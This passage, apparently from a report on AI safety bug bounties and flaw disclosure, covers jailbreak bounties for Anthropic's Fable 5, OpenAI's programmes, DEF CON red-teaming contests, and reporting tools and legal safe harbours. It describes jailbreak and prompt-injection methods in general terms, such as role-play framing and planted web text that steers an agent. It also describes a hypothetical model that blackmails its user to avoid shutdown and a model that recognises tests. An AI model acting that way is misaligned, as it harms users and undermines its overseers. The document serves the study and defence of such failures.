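Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports about 100,000 attempts in the public bounty, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work. These attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them a successful jailbreak. It was so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them engaged. Paying only for successful jailbreaks may not attract enough effort when success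 is this rare.

At the rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about 76% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledged that entrants could not use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made faster progress. Within hours, its staff had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably for a whole one. The institute warned against using these times to compare safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the work at launch as progress towards a universal jailbreak. A few specialists had found a weakness that a large crowd had not, though the crowd worked under tighter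 limits on a harder task.

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

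Anthropic called this a minor jailbreak. It found that less capable models, including some from other developers, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that recalling models over findings this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check its comparison with other models.

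Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The episode exposed a gap in Anthropic's bounties, which concentrated on the most dangerous jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak was enough to take the model off the market for nearly three weeks.

Other claims are harder to assess. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. 0DIN, a bounty programme that accepts jailbreaks, says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already held eleven for Fable 5. 0DIN benefits from such publicity, and a count of jailbreaks is hard to interpret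 without a measure of how serious each one is.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has drafted such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic proposes adding up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
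- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, its severity is 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum severity. Staff may raise it, for example if there is no quick way to block the technique, but may not lower it.

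Severity therefore depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

The scale suits decisions about how quickly to respond, but it would be a poor basis for setting rewards. A technique scores 0 for ease of discovery if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If rewards followed the total score, hunters would earn less for difficult work and for discretion.

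When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also opened a programme on the HackerOne platform where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in the model. The announcement mentioned no rewards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. A universal jailbreak could still exist, because one that is hard to discover or use might not count as critical.

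### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI excluded safety problems from its first bounty programme, which began paying for security vulnerabilities in April 2023. It said they did not fit because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It now runs two further programmes for safety problems.

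| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Conventional vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Safety | Harmful actions by AI agents, prompt injection, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| Biology | Universal jailbreaks on a set biosafety test | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

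OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it kept that maximum but raised the ranges below it. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Clear, reliable reports now earn a higher multiple of the basic reward, which gives hunters a reason to write reports that are easier to check.

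OpenAI opened the safety programme in March 2026, mainly for failures of agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by browsing websites or running software (OpenAI, 2026). One example is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes someone else's AI system follow the third party's instructions. Text on a web page might make a visitor's agent send private data to a stranger. OpenAI pays for such an attack only if it works at least half the time.

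The programme excludes jailbreaks. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they could directly harm users and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix them. OpenAI thus still requires that a flaw be directly fixable, as it did in 2023, but it now recognises that some safety problems meet this requirement. The top reward is $7,500, according to DIGIT.

The biology programme grew out of shorter private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial success.

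### Criticism of scope, secrecy and pay

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that these programmes are too narrow, and objects especially to OpenAI's 50% rule. A prompt injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who used it on 1,000 agents could expect to hijack 100.

OpenAI wants proof that a result is not a fluke, which is reasonable because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If an attack works half the time, five tries have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If it works one time in a hundred, it takes roughly 350 tries to have the same chance. But software can repeat many attacks automatically, so OpenAI could probably accept less reliable ones and pay less for them.

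The post also reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may be looking for problems, or OpenAI may be rejecting too many reports. Outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why.

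The biology programme's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. There is a good case for hiding a working method of extracting dangerous biological information, but a weaker one for hiding how many people tried, how long they spent and whether anyone succeeded. Anthropic published all three for its 2025 test. Anthropic also restricts some rounds to invited researchers, which it says lets it give them timely feedback. The post suggests a trial environment where newcomers without a track record could earn a place.

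### What other developers accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, with data up to August 2025. About 40% ran a bounty, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically, and their policies treated different kinds of flaw very differently.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
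|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accept reports of flaws that let someone cross a familiar security boundary or take the company's own property. Google, for example, pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws such as harmful actions by its agents, leaks of users' data and theft of its models, according to the forum post. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine how it judges reports and decides what to pay for them.

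Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason explains why companies treat prompt injection differently, since the victim of an injection is a user whose agent follows someone else's instructions. That reason holds for a jailbreak that produces rude language, but not for one that helps a user make a weapon, which could harm people outside the session. The second is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, and Anthropic avoids much of that expense by paying for universal ones.

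Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists and users supply many of the incident reports and may notice offensive content more easily than a data leak. Even so, the comparison suggests that bounties leave out much of the harm the public sees.

### Bounties for misalignment

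A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The forum post proposes paying for examples of harmful scheming, such as a model trying to blackmail its user. It also suggests rewarding people who show, under controlled conditions, that an AI system can have a feared ability, such as copying itself and surviving without human help.

Such claims are much harder to check than a jailbreak. Suppose a hunter submits a conversation in which a model threatens to reveal a secret unless its user leaves it running. The model may have been trying to avoid shutdown, or it may have been continuing what it took to be a story, and the hunter may have written the scenario to leave few other options. Repeating the test may not show which explanation is right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised tests without always saying so, and a model that behaves differently when it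 suspects a test could behave well whenever staff try to confirm the report.

A bounty can avoid part of this problem by paying for what a system does, whatever the cause. OpenAI's safety programme already covers harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, went further in 2025 by offering a bounty for reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended goals. It rewarded nine of 295 submissions.

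The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, instead paid for proposed solutions in early 2022. Its prize was for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone, but training it on answers that people believe are correct could teach it to say what a person watching the camera would believe. A system that imitates human judgement would give the same answers as an honest one in every case that people can check.

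Entrants proposed training methods that would produce the honest system. The center's researchers then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce the imitator instead. They could do this by reasoning alone, without observing a real model misbehave or guessing why it did. The center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, compared with about $219 per entry in Twitter's contest. None of the entries solved the problem, but the center paid for promising ideas even when its researchers could find a counterexample.

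## DEF CON contests, shared flaw reports and legal protection

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may enter their bounties, what counts as success and what entrants may publish. Two contests at DEF CON, the conference for which Twitter had organised its bias bounty, gave outsiders more say. Both were red-teaming exercises, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### The 2023 Generative Red Team challenge

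The 2023 contest nearly failed for lack of models. AI Village, the group that runs AI events at DEF CON, had interested a few developers in 2022. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, that interest vanished when ChatGPT came out and people began publicising its failures, because the companies' lawyers and communications staff thought the organisers wanted to do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with students, along with support from the White House, then brought the companies back.

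Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied language models. The organisers agreed to hide which developer had supplied each model and to wait six months before disclosing findings.

Participants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. For example, they could try to extract a hidden credit card number, or get a model to invent a US law or call one group of people less valuable than another. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. In an earlier test run at Howard University, AI Village had found that one person could sort the submissions but it took several to decide the final grades, partly because some answers were offensive only to people who knew the relevant culture.

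The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, which concluded that asking for a story or a role play worked well for getting models to misbehave. Speaking with authority on a subject also worked well, and could make a model agree with something false. Ordinary users do these things too, so they may get wrong answers without meaning to.

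The report could not rank the models because the data did not label them by company. The models were not comparable anyway, since some developers had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete products with extra filters. The 42% is the share of claimed successes that convinced a grader, not the rate at which models fail. The claims came from people who were trying to cause failures and could keep a conversation going until something worked.

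Letting participants choose their tasks also made the data uneven. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 191 about whether a model treats majority and minority groups inconsistently. Such a contest may produce little evidence about the subtler kinds of bias.

### The 2024 bounty on OLMo

For 2024, the organisers wanted stronger evidence. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* argued that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. So participants would have to show that a model tended to go wrong in a particular way.

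Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), which members of the judging panel helped write, describes the contest. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set out in OLMo's model card, a public document that CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* compares to a nutrition label. The organisers deliberately made the card's claims unachievable. The card said that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, which gave participants plenty to disprove.

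Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. The panel, with staff from the Allen Institute and the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, asked whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. It made the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure.

This frustrated participants who were used to software bounties, where one working attack is enough. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. But participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, and by evening the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. A security engineer who had relied on them was annoyed, but after several talks with the panel he learned to document broader failures. He earned $2,350, including a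 $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available, an average of $37 per report submitted. The engineer received almost a third of the money paid out.

McGregor and colleagues are frank about what went wrong:

- The contest's software did not guarantee a refusal when WildGuard detected a harmful request. It only asked OLMo again, with an instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants did not know about it, so many were reporting a fault in the set-up.
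- Participants had no tool for marking each answer as safe or unsafe. They had to describe their results in free text, and spot checks found several reports whose own data contradicted them.
- Some reports needed specialist judgement, for instance on whether a chemical formula was dangerous. The panel had legal and other experts at hand, which a company receiving reports from all over the world could not count on.

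The panel also coached participants in person, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without this. The event is therefore weak evidence that an online programme would work, since nobody would be there to explain a rejection in person.

### When outputs vary from run to run

The panel was right to distrust single examples. Take a filter whose maker says that it lets through no more than 5% of harmful requests. Even if this is true, a tester who tries 20 requests has a

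1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

chance of getting at least one through. Her success is what the documentation predicts. But if she sends 200 harmful requests written in one dialect and 30 get through, where the maker's figure implies about 10, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

A determined tester can still mislead a panel, or herself. If she tries 20 dialects and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, she again has a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw that isn't there. The OLMo contest partly guarded against this because its software logged every prompt and answer, so the panel could see the attempts a participant had left out. Retesting the suspect dialect with new requests would be a better safeguard.

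Some flaw reports don't need to show a failure rate, though. If a company says its model never reveals another customer's data, one confirmed case disproves the claim. A single set of working instructions for a weapon also matters, however rarely the model produces it. The evidence a flaw report needs therefore depends on what the developer promised and how bad one failure would be.

Another drawback of judging a model by its documentation is that the developer can remove a flaw by editing the document. A policy researcher at the contest showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel responded by changing the model card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm by responsible users much less likely. That seems optimistic, since OLMo could still give the advice and few people who ask a chatbot a legal question will have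 read its model card. McGregor and colleagues also suggest that developers list the uses they have evidence for and treat all others as unsupported, which would at least make it harder to make broad promises.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loophole by defining a flaw more widely, as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A company can't escape this definition by promising nothing, but people will disagree about what its policies imply.

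### Catalogues of vulnerabilities, incidents and flaws

Software security has a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each vulnerability its own number. Vendors, researchers and customers can use the number to make sure they are discussing the same weakness, and customers can check whether they have installed the patch for it. AI systems can have CVE entries too, and two researchers obtained the first for machine learning in 2019. But the catalogue is for security weaknesses, so flaws such as a model's bias or tendency to make things up don't fit naturally into it.

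The AI Incident Database assigns numbers to events, whereas CVE assigns them to flaws. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from the database, covering the period up to December 2024. Incidents 541 and 623 both concern court filings that cited cases invented by a chatbot, ChatGPT in one and Google's Bard in the other. No attacker was involved, and CVE would have recorded neither. The entries are evidence of real harm, but the same kind of failure appears to have two numbers, and a developer cannot tell from an account of an event what to repair.

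AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, comes closer to CVE because its entries describe weaknesses rather than events. It also accepts hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. It covers systems from any developer, so in principle one entry could describe the invented cases wherever they occur.

A central catalogue would have trouble keeping up, however. AI Village pointed out in 2024 that the US government's National Vulnerability Database was already falling behind on software reports. Reports that depend on statistics and a particular model's purpose take longer to review.

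### One flaw, many developers

Developers train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so a trick that works on one model often works on others. Products built on another company's model can also inherit its flaws. Research cited in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

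Someone who finds such a flaw has to tell each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If the finder tells only one company, the others stay exposed, and that company has little reason to help its competitors.

In 2025, more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT, proposed a common approach to reporting flaws in AI models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes a standard report template with rules for acting in good faith. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, the plan would also give outsiders permission to probe companies' models and a way to disclose flaws publicly.

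FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, turns the template into a working tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and incident databases. They found five problems:

- Researchers often did not know that a reporting channel existed, or whether they could use it anonymously. Only three of the 12 systems allowed this.
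- Systems accepted different kinds of flaw and sorted them into incompatible categories.
- Forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and many still omitted details that developers need, such as whether someone used a model through its website or inside another product.
- Developers showed little sign of passing reports to one another.
- Few systems warned people about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

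A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

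The software then writes a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. If the reporter named a model, the suggestions include its developer and relevant security agencies and databases. The reporter chooses who gets the report, or downloads it and sends it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal.

When released, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and nobody had yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also cannot make organisations respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

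Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearing house to grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and pay finders from a fund that the developers supply. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes among software vendors since 1988. The gap they describe is real, though Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and may have an interest in how such a body works.

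### Buyers and sponsors who did not build the model

0DIN, a bounty owned by Firefox maker Mozilla, accepts reports about any company's AI system. Like an exploit broker, it buys flaws in products it did not make. But brokers keep flaws from the vendor, whereas 0DIN, according to the FLARE-AI survey, coordinates with other organisations and has a route to public disclosure. A business that sold its customers early warning of jailbreaks would have more reason to keep them secret, and so would be more like a broker.

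Gray Swan, the security firm that ran Anthropic's bounties for Claude Fable 5, works for the developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the firm opened its largest competition in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents in simulated environments with prompt injection. Gray Swan required a human participant to drive each agent being tested, and barred anyone it caught ignoring an agent's misbehaviour.

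Gray Swan connects finders with buyers, as a broker does, and its private contests require non-disclosure agreements. But its buyers are the companies that can fix the flaws. Joint sponsorship also suits flaws that affect several developers, because contestants can try one method on many models. However, the firm gives up some independence. In an earlier contest with the UK AI Security Institute, it published success rates by model but kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request.

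Money may not be the main constraint. When Gray Swan began its contests in 2024, its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at fooling chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and the firm's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work.

### The legal risk to testers

Safety testers often have to make requests that a developer's terms of service forbid. The developer may suspend their accounts or sue them. In the United States, it could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works.

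*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator plagiarised. Most of the legal threats the paper cites involved social media or conventional security research, so for AI researchers, losing an account seems the more immediate danger. How many people the risk deters is unknown, because the evidence comes from conversations among researchers who did the work anyway.

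They asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits against people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, either by letting universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves at the time.

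OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. But no company can promise immunity from prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but its definition of their work refers to security flaws, which may not include a model's racist answers.

Researchers also sought protection from copyright law. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress adopted all of her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*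 (2024).

Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but thought Congress or another agency was better placed to act. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Perlmutter attributing the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms" and not to Section 1201. The refusal did not make AI testing illegal. If Perlmutter was right, an exemption would have done little for a researcher whose account a company had closed, and only a promise from the company itself would help.

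### What companies promised in 2026

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it covers some research whose status is uncertain under the Justice Department's policy. It protects testers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it, and the two sides can still disagree about whether a tester acted in good faith. For the older security version, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers both sides to common best practice if they disagree, so a tester has no independent judge.

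Anthropic's disclosure rules depend on the type of jailbreak. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though the programme pays nothing. Reporters can also tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks cannot disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government after the Fable 5 suspension.

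Google sends people who find jailbreaks to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak method, and they got no confirmation that anyone had received their report.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict testing. A company that receives a request for nerve agent instructions cannot tell whether it comes from a researcher or an attacker, and a general exemption for research would let attackers claim to be researchers. Publishing a jailbreak before a fix is ready helps attackers, and if the method works on other companies' models, one developer's fix does not make publication safe. Google also says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which makes a 90-day deadline hard to meet.

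Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that a safe harbour does not protect attackers, because it covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This is convincing for bias, privacy and most other flaws. It is less convincing for weapons, where advance approval of testers makes sense because a later review cannot take back instructions that the model has already given.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing the non-disclosure agreements so that researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could notify governments and other affected developers sooner. Neither change would help attackers much.
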